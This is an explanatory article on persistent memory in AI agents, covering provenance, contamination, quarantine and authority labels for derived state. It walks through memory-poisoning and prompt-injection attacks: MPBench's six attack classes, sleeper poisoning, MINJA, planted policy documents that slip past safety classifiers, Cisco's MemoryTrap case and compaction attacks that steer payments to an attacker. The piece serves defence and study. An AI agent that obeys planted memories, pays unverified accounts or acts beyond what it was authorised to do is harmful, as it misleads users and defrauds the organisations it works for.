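# Persistent memory in AI agents: provenance, contamination, quarantine and the repair of derived state

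## What agents store and what they derive from it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or paying an invoice, and reading the results. A session is one conversation or one run of a task, and persistent memory is anything the agent stores that is available in later sessions. Agents can use it to keep a user's preferences, the state of a project or a method that worked last time. They also write summaries, ready-made answers and step-by-step procedures from what they have stored. If an agent stores a false sentence from a web page, the error can therefore carry over into later sessions, and it can remain in a procedure based on that sentence even after someone deletes the sentence.

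Consumer products now work this way. According to Glennon's Syracuse University guide, *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, Anthropic gave persistent memory to all users of its Claude assistant in March 2026. After each chat, the assistant extracts details such as the user's role and preferences and keeps them in a running summary, rather than saving the whole conversation.

### From one session to the next

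A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. In each call, it receives a stretch of text, the context window, and returns more text. It can use only what is in that window and what training has fixed in its weights, and the window has a maximum length. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a widely used memory system, argues that larger windows only postpone the problem. Months of conversation outgrow any window, and a detail that matters may sit among thousands of words about something else. In the paper's example, a user mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, and in the next session an assistant without persistent memory suggests chicken for dinner.

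Models act through tool calls, which are structured outputs that name a function and its arguments. The surrounding program runs the function and puts the result into the context window. Memory often works the same way. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, the model requests file operations and the developer's application performs them. The agent checks its memory directory before it starts a task and reads the files back in later conversations. A companion feature, context editing, clears old tool results from the window as it fills up but leaves the memory files in place. The agent can therefore still have its notes on a web page after the page itself has been cleared from the context window.

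*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four triggers for a memory write. An input may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, may tell it to save whatever seems relevant. The program may force a compaction when the context window is full or the session ends, and the model then condenses the history into a shorter text. Or the agent may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable skill. The stored wording is dictated only in the first case, and in the other three the model decides what to keep and writes the text itself.

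Much of that composing is consolidation, in which a model rewrites raw observations into shorter memories. Mem0 does this in two phases. First, after each exchange, a model receives the latest pair of messages, a summary of the conversation so far and (in the published experiments) the ten messages before that pair, and extracts candidate facts. Next, the system fetches the ten stored memories most similar to each candidate, and the model picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that it contradicts, or change nothing.

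Most of the systems that *RecMem* (2026) reviews run a model over every incoming interaction, whether or not it is worth keeping. AWS sells a memory system that stores the raw conversation first, then extracts and consolidates information from it in the background. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes a later stage, "memory evolution", in which a system continues to consolidate and abstract what it has already stored.

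Consolidation can generalise as well as shorten. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the store ends up with a single record that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. That preference is inferred from the three corrections. The inference is probably right, but the user never stated the preference, and the record is worded just as it would be if they had.

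Most systems retrieve memories by similarity. A model converts each stored text and the query into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a study of five memory systems, defines default retrieval as R(q, M, k), the k records in store M that lie closest to query q, with no other restriction, and sets k to 10. Closeness reflects subject, so a right and a wrong account number for the same supplier may both lie very near the question "where do we pay this supplier?", and the ranking does not show which is correct.

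The program then places the retrieved texts in the context window, and the model answers or makes a tool call. The agent may also store the outcome, in which case the cycle of writing, consolidating, retrieving and acting repeats with the agent's earlier output among the inputs.

### Source records and derived state

For tracing and repairing errors in an agent's memory, where a stored item came from matters more than what it contains. A source record is a stored item taken directly from an input, such as a user message, a web page or a tool result. Derived state consists of stored items made from other stored items. Taxonomies of agent memory usually sort it by content instead. Dash and colleagues, for instance, divide long-term memory into facts, past experience and procedures.

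| Stored item | What it holds | Source or derived |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Messages, page text and tool results as they arrived | Source records, apart from the agent's own replies |
| Cached tool outputs | A tool's result, kept to save a second call | Source record while the copy is exact |
| Extracted facts | Short statements that a model drew from a log | Derived |
| Summaries | A condensed account of a conversation or document | Derived |
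| Cached answers | A reply the agent composed and keeps for reuse | Derived |
| Embeddings and indexes | Numbers and lookup structures computed from stored text | Derived |
| Procedures and skills | Steps or code for a recurring task | Derived if the agent wrote them from experience; source records if someone supplied them |
| Instruction files | Standing rules that the agent loads at the start of a session | Source records if a person wrote them; derived where the agent has added to them from memory |
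| Fine-tuned adapters | Small sets of extra model weights, trained on stored data | Derived |

Even a raw conversation log mixes the user's words with the agent's, and the agent may have based its replies on older memories. If a later consolidation treats the whole log as fresh evidence, it stores an old inference again as a new observation.

Skills deserve special care because an agent runs them. The model may still weigh a wrong fact in memory against other evidence, but a wrong line in a skill executes when the skill runs. The standard example of an agent that stores skills is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes how Voyager saves each verified routine as executable JavaScript, files it under a plain-language description and combines it with others for new tasks.

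Fine-tuned adapters are the form of derived state furthest removed from stored text. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) cites a survey that separates memory held as text from "parametric" memory, which is held in the model's weights. An operator can search a text store for a bad sentence and delete it, but can't do this in an adapter because training has spread the sentence's influence over millions of numbers.

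The term "source record" describes an item's place in the history of the store, not whether the item is trustworthy. A scam email that the agent has stored word for word is still a source record.

### What reaches the model

A store may hold metadata about a record that the model never sees. Shen and colleagues describe a record r by its text, txt(r); its timestamp, τ(r); and a status flag, ρ(r), which is 1 if the store reports the record revoked, 0 if it reports it current, and ⊥ if it exposes no status. In what they call "the standard application pattern", only txt(r) goes into the prompt on retrieval. When two contradictory policies are retrieved together, the prompt therefore doesn't show which one is out of date.

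Library defaults also often leave out where a memory came from. LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, has a function called *create_stuff_documents_chain* that inserts a list of documents into a prompt. By default it inserts only their content, and a developer who wants dates and sources must name those fields in a custom template. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), which trains a model to manage a memory store, the search tool returns identifiers and text. Mem0's published prompt for answering questions includes more. It groups memories by speaker, supplies timestamps and tells the model to prefer the most recent memory when two conflict. But it has no field for the message or page a memory came from, so a newer mistaken memory takes precedence over an older correct one.

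This design is optional. LlamaIndex is a comparable toolkit, and its manual, *Defining and Customizing Documents*, describes the opposite default, in which the software adds a document's metadata to its text both when it computes embeddings and when it calls the model. These are only the defaults of particular tools, so "usually" rests here more on the judgement of Shen and colleagues than on a count of deployed agents.

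Passing metadata to the model has limited value. The software can pass on only what was recorded, so if the consolidation step stored a fact without its source, no later setting can recover the source. A more basic problem, as Dash and colleagues point out, is that models process everything in the window as one flat sequence of tokens, with no structural line between instructions and data. A label reading "source: unverified web page" is therefore just more text, which the model may weigh properly or ignore, and a hostile page could include a false label that marks it as trusted.

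### Four questions about any stored item

People tend to combine four separate questions when they ask whether a memory is "reliable": where it came from, whether it is true, whether it is still in force, and what it may justify. Much of the trouble with agent memory starts with this confusion. An item's provenance is the record of where it came from and which items it was made from. Its authority is what it may justify, which can range from informing an answer to permitting a payment.

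Suppose that on Monday an agent checks the company calendar, finds that Thursday at three is free, and stores that result. On Tuesday a colleague books the slot. The stored result has a known origin and was true when the agent saved it, but it is now out of date. Even on Monday, it justified only the conclusion that the slot was free. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which the calendar example comes from, notes that such a tool may confirm that a slot is free without authorising the conclusion that the user intends to book it. An agent that booked the slot on that basis would exceed its instructions, even if the result was true and came from a good source.

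Checking one question can leave the others unanswered. In one test case, Shen and colleagues use a company's old rule that a single reviewer may approve a software release, which a stricter rule has since replaced. The old rule passes every check of origin because the company wrote it, but the agent also needs to know whether the rule still applies at the time of reading.

Records of which memories an agent used also don't show whether those memories justified its actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A log showing that the agent consulted a memory before it acted is therefore good evidence that the memory influenced the action, but no evidence that the memory was true or that the agent should have acted on it.

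Other divisions are possible. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses six properties, none of which is truth: authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability.

### The running example: a supplier's bank account

Suppose an agent handles payments for a company. It reads a web page, W, which gives a new bank account for one of the company's suppliers. A user tells it in a message, U, that the company pays this supplier monthly, after the finance department approves. The agent stores both and writes a summary of them, S. From S it writes a payment procedure, P, and a cached answer, C, for the next time someone asks about the supplier. Weeks later, it follows P and makes a payment, A.

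The derivation graph has an edge from each stored item to every item made from it. Here, edges run from W and U to S, so S has two parents. Edges also run from S to P and C. The payment A is an event in the world, not a stored item, but a full record would also link it to P, because deleting P does not return the money. W and U are source records; S, P and C are derived state. A descendant of a record is any item derived from it, directly or through intermediate items, so S, P and C are descendants of both W and U.

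This graph describes what happened, whether or not the system recorded it. In the algorithm that Chhikara and colleagues publish for Mem0, a new memory is stored with an identifier, the text of the fact and the name of the operation, but not its parents. An operator who later doubted W would have to guess which memories depended on it. The same paper describes another framework, LoCoMo, that keeps with each observation a reference to the dialogue turns behind it, so recording parents is feasible, at least for the first step of derivation.

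The four questions have different answers for different parts of S. The payment schedule came from the user, who was entitled to set it. The account number came from a web page, and nobody has checked whether it is correct. Even if it is correct today, the supplier may change banks next month. W alone justifies only the statement that a web page lists this account. U does not support the account number either, because it covers when to pay and on whose approval, but not where to send the money.

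Most of the remaining terms describe something that can go wrong with this graph, or something that an operator can do about it.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The presence in memory of false, hostile or unverified content, or of items derived from it, whether or not anyone intended it | The unchecked account number, in W and in everything that repeats it |
| Memory poisoning | Contamination that an attacker causes on purpose | A fraudster planted the number on W |
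| Provenance laundering | A rewriting that keeps what a text asks for but removes the sign that it came from an untrusted source | S gives the number and omits the web page |
| Non-amplification | The rule that a derived claim may carry no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it | The number in S may justify no more than W could |
| Endorsement | A recorded act by which an authorised person or system raises an item's authority for a stated purpose | Finance confirms the number with the supplier and approves it for payments |
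| Quarantine | A state in which the store keeps an item, but the agent can neither retrieve it for use nor justify an action by it until someone has checked it | The store holds S back until finance has confirmed the number |
| Revocation | Declaring that a stored item is no longer valid, whether or not anyone deletes it | Finance marks W invalid |
| Cascade | An invalidated item together with all its descendants | W, S, P and C, with payment A as their effect outside the store |
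| Restore | Returning an agent's stored state to an earlier saved copy | An operator loads a backup from a day when S was already in memory |

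## How false or hostile content enters memory

An agent's memory can become contaminated without an attacker. In the running example, the account number from web page W contaminates the store as soon as the agent saves it, whether a fraudster planted the number or the supplier's own staff mistyped it. Even a correct number counts as contamination until someone checks it.

Prompt injection is the attack most similar to memory poisoning. An attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. The effect ends with the session unless the agent writes something to memory. Dash and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by effort, since a prompt injection must be in the context window every time it works, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

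Training-data poisoning changes a model's weights, so it can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a contaminated memory affects only the agents that read the store that holds it. An ordinary model error is a false statement in an answer, and it becomes contamination if the agent saves the answer to memory.

### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues distinguish four triggers for a memory write, each of which is also a channel for an attacker: an explicit instruction, a standing policy in the system prompt, compaction and the creation of a skill. They assume a weak attacker who can only plant text in material that the agent will read, and can't see or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user. They list nine weaknesses that let even this attacker use the channels.

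False or hostile content can enter memory because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data and, when the context window mixes several sources, can't reliably identify which one supplied a given sentence. Developers' prompts can also contribute. A policy of saving "relevant" information leaves the choice to the model's judgement, and compaction prompts typically lack an instruction to treat trusted and untrusted material differently.

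The other five come from the surrounding software:

- Nothing checks an item between the decision to save it and the write.
- All sources share one context window, so text from one page can affect what the agent saves about everything else.
- Outsiders can bring on compaction by supplying enough text to fill the window.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- Some agents revise their skills after use and count every run that finishes without an error as confirmation, so a bad step can become more firmly established over time.

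Apart from the deliberate triggering of compaction, all of these let in honest mistakes as readily as hostile text.

### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues sort attacks by the weakness they exploit. The illustrations here are harmless ones.

| Attack class | Mechanism | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Outside text contains an instruction to remember something | A gardening page asks assistants to remember that the reader loves tulips |
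| Conditional command insertion | The instruction takes effect only when the user gives a common reply, such as agreement | The page makes the tulip memory depend on the user's next "yes" |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Repetition makes a claim look important when the model condenses the history | Several pages praise tulips in different words, and the summary keeps the praise |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement looks like the useful background that the agent's policy tells it to save | A staff guide gives the wrong closing time for the canteen |
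| False precedent insertion | Outside text imitates the agent's own record of a past success | A file describes an earlier job in which the agent supposedly sorted photos by colour |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task includes an extra step, which the agent then saves as part of a skill | The agent learns to save every report twice |

The first three are "strong-signal" attacks, which contain wording or patterns that a filter could recognise. The others are "weak-signal" attacks and read like legitimate content.

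Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to measure all six. In each case, an agent performs a normal task, such as handling email or running code, with material that includes hostile text. After the session, a second model checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then responds to a related question in a new session, and the second model judges whether the response follows the planted instruction. The researchers tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

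| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Fact injection | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
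| Skill-procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

About 43% of attempts on Hermes reached memory and changed a later session, compared with about 5% on OpenClaw. These figures are the product of the two rates for each class, averaged across classes. Since both agents ran the same model, the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters and copies stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the settings that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. That is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which setting matters most.

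Of the four prompt-injection filters tested, PromptArmor did best, but it caught only 43% of weak-signal attacks, compared with 84% of strong-signal ones. A sentence that gives the wrong closing time looks just like one that gives the right time, so a filter that reads only the sentence has little basis for telling them apart.

The benchmark used only one model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, which may have made the model more cautious.

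### From storage to later effect

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) traces planted memories through each stage. It calls the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory can lie dormant until a later conversation touches on its subject. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives the assistant to read, and tries to get the assistant to save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a brand of drink.

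For the first stage, storage, the researchers made 700 pairs, each containing a document and an invented memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the memory was about how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and in the other 200 it was about actions such as using tools. An automated search found wording that worked across many documents.

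When the model controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the planted conversational memories and 91.5% of the planted memories about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. The rates fell for all six models when a separate memory manager read the exchange afterwards and decided what to save. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer planted memories when the researchers ran it in a software setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

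The second stage was retrieval. The researchers put 400 planted memories into stores that also held harmless ones, then opened new conversations without the original document. Related questions retrieved the planted memory in 90–98% of cases, and unrelated questions did so in 3–18%.

In the third stage, the researchers tested whether a retrieved memory changed what the assistant did. After a related question, it did in 42–85% of conversations and 60–89% of agent tasks, depending on the model. Their headline figure of 60–89% therefore applies only to memories that have already been stored and retrieved into the context window. Across all stages, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of conversations and 3–66% of agent tasks when the questions were related. With unrelated questions, its success rate never exceeded 5%.

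Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the intended memory on each. Because they picked these from attacks that had already succeeded, the trial confirms that the problem exists in public products but doesn't measure how often an attack would work.

Instructions in the system prompt helped some models a great deal. With one optimised set, the model Kimi-K2.6 stored conversational memories 6.2% of the time, down from 95%. The rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack to the new prompt.

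### Stores that several people use

An attacker who uses the same agent as the victim can contaminate the agent's memory by asking questions, without supplying a document. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents that keep every user's questions, and the agent's reasoning about them, in one store. For each new question, the agent retrieves the most similar past cases as worked examples.

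In the MINJA attack, an ordinary user adds to a question a false remark that leads the agent to treat one thing as another. The agent works the remark into its reasoning and saves the question and reasoning to memory. Over several rounds, the attacker shortens the remark until the stored question looks normal and only the faulty reasoning remains. When someone else asks a similar question, the agent may retrieve that record and copy its reasoning.

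Across three agents using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attack got its reasoning into memory in 98.2% of attempts on average. The agents then followed it for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The test conditions favoured the attacker because the memory stores started empty or with four records, and the researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with only 30 or 50 harmless ones. When the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records but stayed above 80% on another and in a simulated online shop.

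*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that attacks requiring direct access to the agent are impractical because the attacker would need a user's credentials. This objection is weaker when all of a company's staff share one agent and its memory, since any employee then has the access that MINJA requires.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with even less access, who can upload one document to a store that three cooperating agents consult. The document imitates a compliance policy and contains no command. In their example, agents preparing a report for a company's board retrieve the false policy and include customer identifiers that the real rules forbid. The researchers wrote 70 such documents for finance and health care. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agents' written reasoning cited the planted document as the authority for including the data. In a 20-session simulation,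 a measure of safe behaviour fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there.

Four safety classifiers flagged nothing at about 510 checkpoints, though they flagged every MINJA record. The researchers had chosen documents that human reviewers found plausible and not very worrying, so the result shows that a careful writer can get such documents past these filters. It doesn't measure how often the filters catch hostile documents in general.

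In all 64 cases examined in the study, a published method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems attributed the failure to the model. An operator who relied on that result would retrain the model and leave the document in the store.

### Harm that no single record shows

A record may do harm only in combination with other records or after a later event. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases designed around this problem. The simplest cases contain one openly harmful record. Others spread the harmful content over several records that each look innocent. For example, an agent may store three separate records: an office has two printers, the newer one is faster, and the newer one is on the third floor. An agent that retrieves all three sends its print jobs to the third floor, even if the newer printer is really on the first. A third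 group uses a record that has no effect until a certain occasion. An instruction about month-end reports, for example, has no effect until the agent prepares one.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models with three kinds of memory store. The models gave the right answer 94.4% of the time with clean memory, and the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time with poisoned memory and no defence. Content that arrived in tool results or in messages from other agents corrupted more answers than content in user messages did. Stores that kept text whole were the most vulnerable. Stores that split text into separate facts were less vulnerable because splitting diluted the planted content.

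A consistency check on each new record worked well against open attacks and less well against the rest:

| Form of attack | Attacker's answer, no defence | Attacker's answer, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Several records in combination | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| One record that waits for an occasion | 76.7% | 27.8% |

The attacks in the second row often failed unless the agent retrieved several of the planted records together. Combining several defences reduced the overall rate to 10.7%. *MemSecBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to memory repair, with 310 linked cases.

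### A case in a deployed product

Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* reports that they named the attack MemoryTrap. According to Cisco, the attack starts when a user asks the assistant to set up an untrusted project and approves the installation of its software packages. A hostile package can then run code that changes the assistant's global settings and rewrites its memory files for every project on the machine.

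Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, and the model treated them as high-authority instructions. In Cisco's demonstration, the poisoning survived restarts, and the assistant recommended keeping a secret access key in the project's source code and gave no warning.

In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running under the user's account, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Anthropic has a point, because an attacker who can run code on someone's computer can do a lot of damage without touching an assistant's memory. But the memory files let one bad installation influence the assistant's advice in unrelated projects.

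There is also some evidence of memory poisoning in ordinary use. Ahad and colleagues cite a February 2026 finding by Microsoft's Defender security team that 31 companies in 14 industries were poisoning the memory of AI assistants. The companies were trying to plant recommendations, so the finding gives little indication of how often criminals use the same route for fraud or sabotage.

### Contamination without an attacker

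Suppose a faulty exchange-rate service returns last week's rate, and the agent saves it as today's. The service is legitimate and the agent copied its result exactly, but the record is false. A correct result tomorrow won't remove it unless the memory system detects that both records concern the same thing.

Suppose a user says during an office move, "Send the post to Leeds this week," and the agent saves only that the post goes to Leeds. The user was entitled to give the instruction, and the agent was right to follow it that week, but the saved record has lost its end date. A filter for hostile text would have no reason to stop the record.

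An agent can also introduce errors itself, by saving a wrong answer, later retrieving it as evidence and repeating it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, isolated this loop in an experiment. They invented a company and a figure for it, so that no model could know the answer from training. The memory store began with ten records about that figure. In the main test, nine of them gave a wrong figure that differed from the right one by a single digit. At each step, the program drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store. The program never deleted anything, so after 150 steps the store held 160 records.

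The researchers describe the model's part in this by a copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records is false. They measured it during the runs. Averaging over the random draws from a store with false share f gives γ_eff(f). One new record then changes the expected false share of a store of n records from f to (nf + γ_eff(f))/(n + 1). The change per step is

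(γ_eff(f) − f)/(n + 1),

which is close to (γ_eff(f) − f)/n, the form that Chen and colleagues use. The false share tends to rise if the model gives false answers more often than false records occur in the store, and to fall if it gives them less often. It can't reach 1, because the one true record from the start never leaves. With 160 records, the ceiling is 159/160, or about 0.994.

Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a false share above 0.51 and 39 ended below 0.31. Only eight ended in between, compared with about 45 if the final shares had been spread evenly. The runs separate because a model becomes more likely to copy an error as more of the retrieved records contain it, and the first few answers largely determine whether a run ends high or low. More capable models were also affected, with 85% of their runs ending above 0.51, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

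Early correction matters because a true record lowers the false share more when the store is small. Adding one true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which lowers it by about 9% when n is 10 and by less than 1% when n is 150. In the experiments, too, a fixed number of checks against the truth helped more when they came early. A rule that admitted only answers consistent with the existing records raised the false share to 0.993 for every model, because false records were already the majority. Labels showing where records came from had no effect unless they also tracked which records were true.

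The invented company is close to a worst case, because the models had no prior knowledge of it to weigh against the stored records. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 real facts. When every retrieved record was false, the models copied the error 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best.

Random retrieval also affects the results. When the researchers ranked records by embedding similarity instead, the share of runs that ended in the high group fell by 50 percentage points if one record in ten was false at the start, but rose by about 7 points if nine in ten were. The ceiling applies only to stores that never overwrite or delete records, so it does not hold for a system like Mem0, which can do both. The researchers also planted the first false records themselves, so the results concern how errors spread through a store, not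 how often an agent makes the first one.

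## How stored text gains authority its source never had

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, origin labels did not stop a false figure from spreading, but a record's origin still matters when deciding which actions the record can justify. If an agent's memory shows that an account number came from a web page, the agent can refuse to send money to that account, even if it cannot check the number.

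Provenance laundering removes this safeguard by rewriting a text so that its untrusted source is no longer visible. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells agents to resume a workflow whenever they set up a monitor. The agent saves this as the user's own workflow, and in a later session the instruction appears to have the user's approval. The stored sentence need not be false or look hostile. In the running example, summary S launders the account number if it repeats the number without mentioning web page W.

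The argument for a technical defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consolidation rewrites text.
2. A rewrite can drop the source.
3. The model that later reads the text judges its authority by the wording.
4. The software must therefore keep a record of authority outside the text, where no rewrite can change it.

Consolidation rewrites text by definition, although some stores avoid it by keeping every message word for word. It takes experiments to find out whether the source gets lost and whether models then rely on the wording.

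### How often the source gets lost

Zhan and colleagues took 50 customer-service conversations and, for each of seven kinds of claim, wrote two versions of every conversation, making 350 pairs. In one version, the user stated the claim. In the other, it came only from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then consolidated the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory products.

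In 48 of the 49 combinations, some stored memories implied more authority than their source allowed. The average rate was only 17.8%, mainly because the models left 74% of the unauthorised claims out of memory. About two-thirds of the claims they did store lost their source. The one combination without a failure stored none of the claims.

The failure rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8% when the researchers told the models to keep the claim. It fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement, and the models still kept 82.5% of the claims. A developer can therefore prevent most, but not all, of this loss with a prompt.

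Consolidation can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that a fictional employee, Alice, had become an administrator. Both products rewrote all five wordings of the remark as fact, while a store that kept messages word for word never did. Zep, a product that reconciles new facts with old ones, turned rumours into fact in 11 of 12 tests, but did not do so in any of the 12 tests with "probably".

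### How models read what remains

Kwon next put different versions of the claim about Alice into the prompt of an agent that grants or refuses access. Alice was only a viewer. When Kwon stated flatly in the prompt that she was an administrator, each of the five models approved 81% of the requests, a figure set by the mix of requests in the test. A false reference to the "system of record" made no difference. Attributing the claim to a user lowered the rate substantially for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which approved 47%.

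Expressions of doubt had more effect. With "probably", the two Claude models approved nothing and the other three approved 24–40% of requests. But "reportedly" had the same effect as a flat statement on four of the five models. The models also made the opposite error, refusing requests they should have granted when Alice was an administrator but a memory confidently listed her as a viewer. Most of the models were older or smaller ones, and GPT-5.4, which Kwon added later, approved only 5% of requests when the memory was hearsay.

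Zhan and colleagues found that models take some account of a named source. They gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it. When the memory omitted the source, it was identical in authorised and unauthorised cases, and the models took the relevant action at nearly the same rate in both (49.4% and 50.3%). When the memory named the source, they took the action in 53.6% of authorised cases and 40.5% of unauthorised ones. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that only wording counts, but naming the source in the text is a weak safeguard.

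Separate authority labels worked much better. With correct labels, the rate of unauthorised actions fell to 5.8%, or 2.7% if the text also named the source. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when it had only the label, because the test relied on the model to follow the label. In a complete pipeline from conversation to action, model-assigned labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 to none, while the success rate on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%.

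### What a better reader could not do

Future models may read sources more carefully, but Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit that applies to any system that judges by text alone. Suppose that either a legitimate source or an attacker wrote a certain record. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the system reads if the source was legitimate, and P_A the distribution if it was the attacker. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the system permits the action in each case. Then

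p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The system's decision depends only on the text, so its decisions can't differ between the two cases by more than the texts do. If an attacker copies the format and typical values of legitimate records exactly, the right-hand side is 0, and the system accepts forged records as often as real ones.

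In their experiments on compaction, the researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, another programming agent, and every time the agent presented the compacted summary as a user message. This undermines Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's latest request. In one test, a user had said whom to pay, an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another when it worked from the summary, but never when it worked from the user's own words. The summarising models often flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data, which fits the theorem, since a false account number looks like a true one.

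Fei and colleagues fix this by letting only the user's original messages determine what the agent may do. The agent still reads the summary, but separate software attaches an authentication code to each user message on arrival and carries the messages unchanged through compaction. The software also checks their order and completeness, so an attacker can't replay an old request or drop a later cancellation. If a check fails, the agent isn't allowed to act. In 40 test runs under attack, no attacker's action succeeded.

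This separates the user's words from everyone else's, but it can't distinguish a supplier's genuine notice from a forged one. Someone has to authenticate the notice itself to do that. The system also treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words, so pasting in the text of W gives the account number the user's authority.

### The non-amplification rule

Once the software stores authority outside the text, it needs a rule for items made from several sources. Xu and colleagues write non-amplification, which caps a claim at the level of its least trusted source, in a form equivalent to

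auth(q) ≤ min{auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)},

where q is a single claim in a stored item, supp(q) is the set of source records that support it, and auth gives the level of authority.

Summary S contains two claims that need different labels. The account number comes only from W, so it should have no more authority than a web page. The rule that the company pays monthly once finance has approved comes only from message U, so it keeps the user's authority. Labeling all of S at W's level would make the agent treat the user's rule as a stranger's suggestion, while labeling it all at U's level would make the account number appear to have the user's backing. A payment depends on both claims, so the account number's label must be able to block the payment.

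Because the rule uses the lowest level among the sources, it is strict even when good and bad sources agree. If the company's own records and W gave the same number, the number would stay at W's level until someone endorsed it, even though the company's records would have been enough on their own. The rule also can't detect when a trusted record has expired.

### The precedent in information-flow control

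Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, traces this idea to Biba's integrity model (1977), a computer security model that keeps less trustworthy data from influencing anything more trustworthy. Information-flow control applies this by labeling data and deriving each new item's label from the labels of its inputs, so anything made partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. A separate set of labels can record who may read the data.

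An exception to a trust label is called an endorsement, and an exception to a secrecy label is called a declassification. Finance would declassify the account number by allowing the agent to publish it. Xu and colleagues use "declassification" for a recorded event that raises trust, which is usually called an endorsement.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft research system. FIDES labels every message and tool result, and ordinary program code checks the labels before any action with serious consequences. If the model has read an untrusted email, the code can block it from sending a message to an outside address, whatever instructions the email contained. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks, FIDES stopped all the attacks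 when it had suitable policies.

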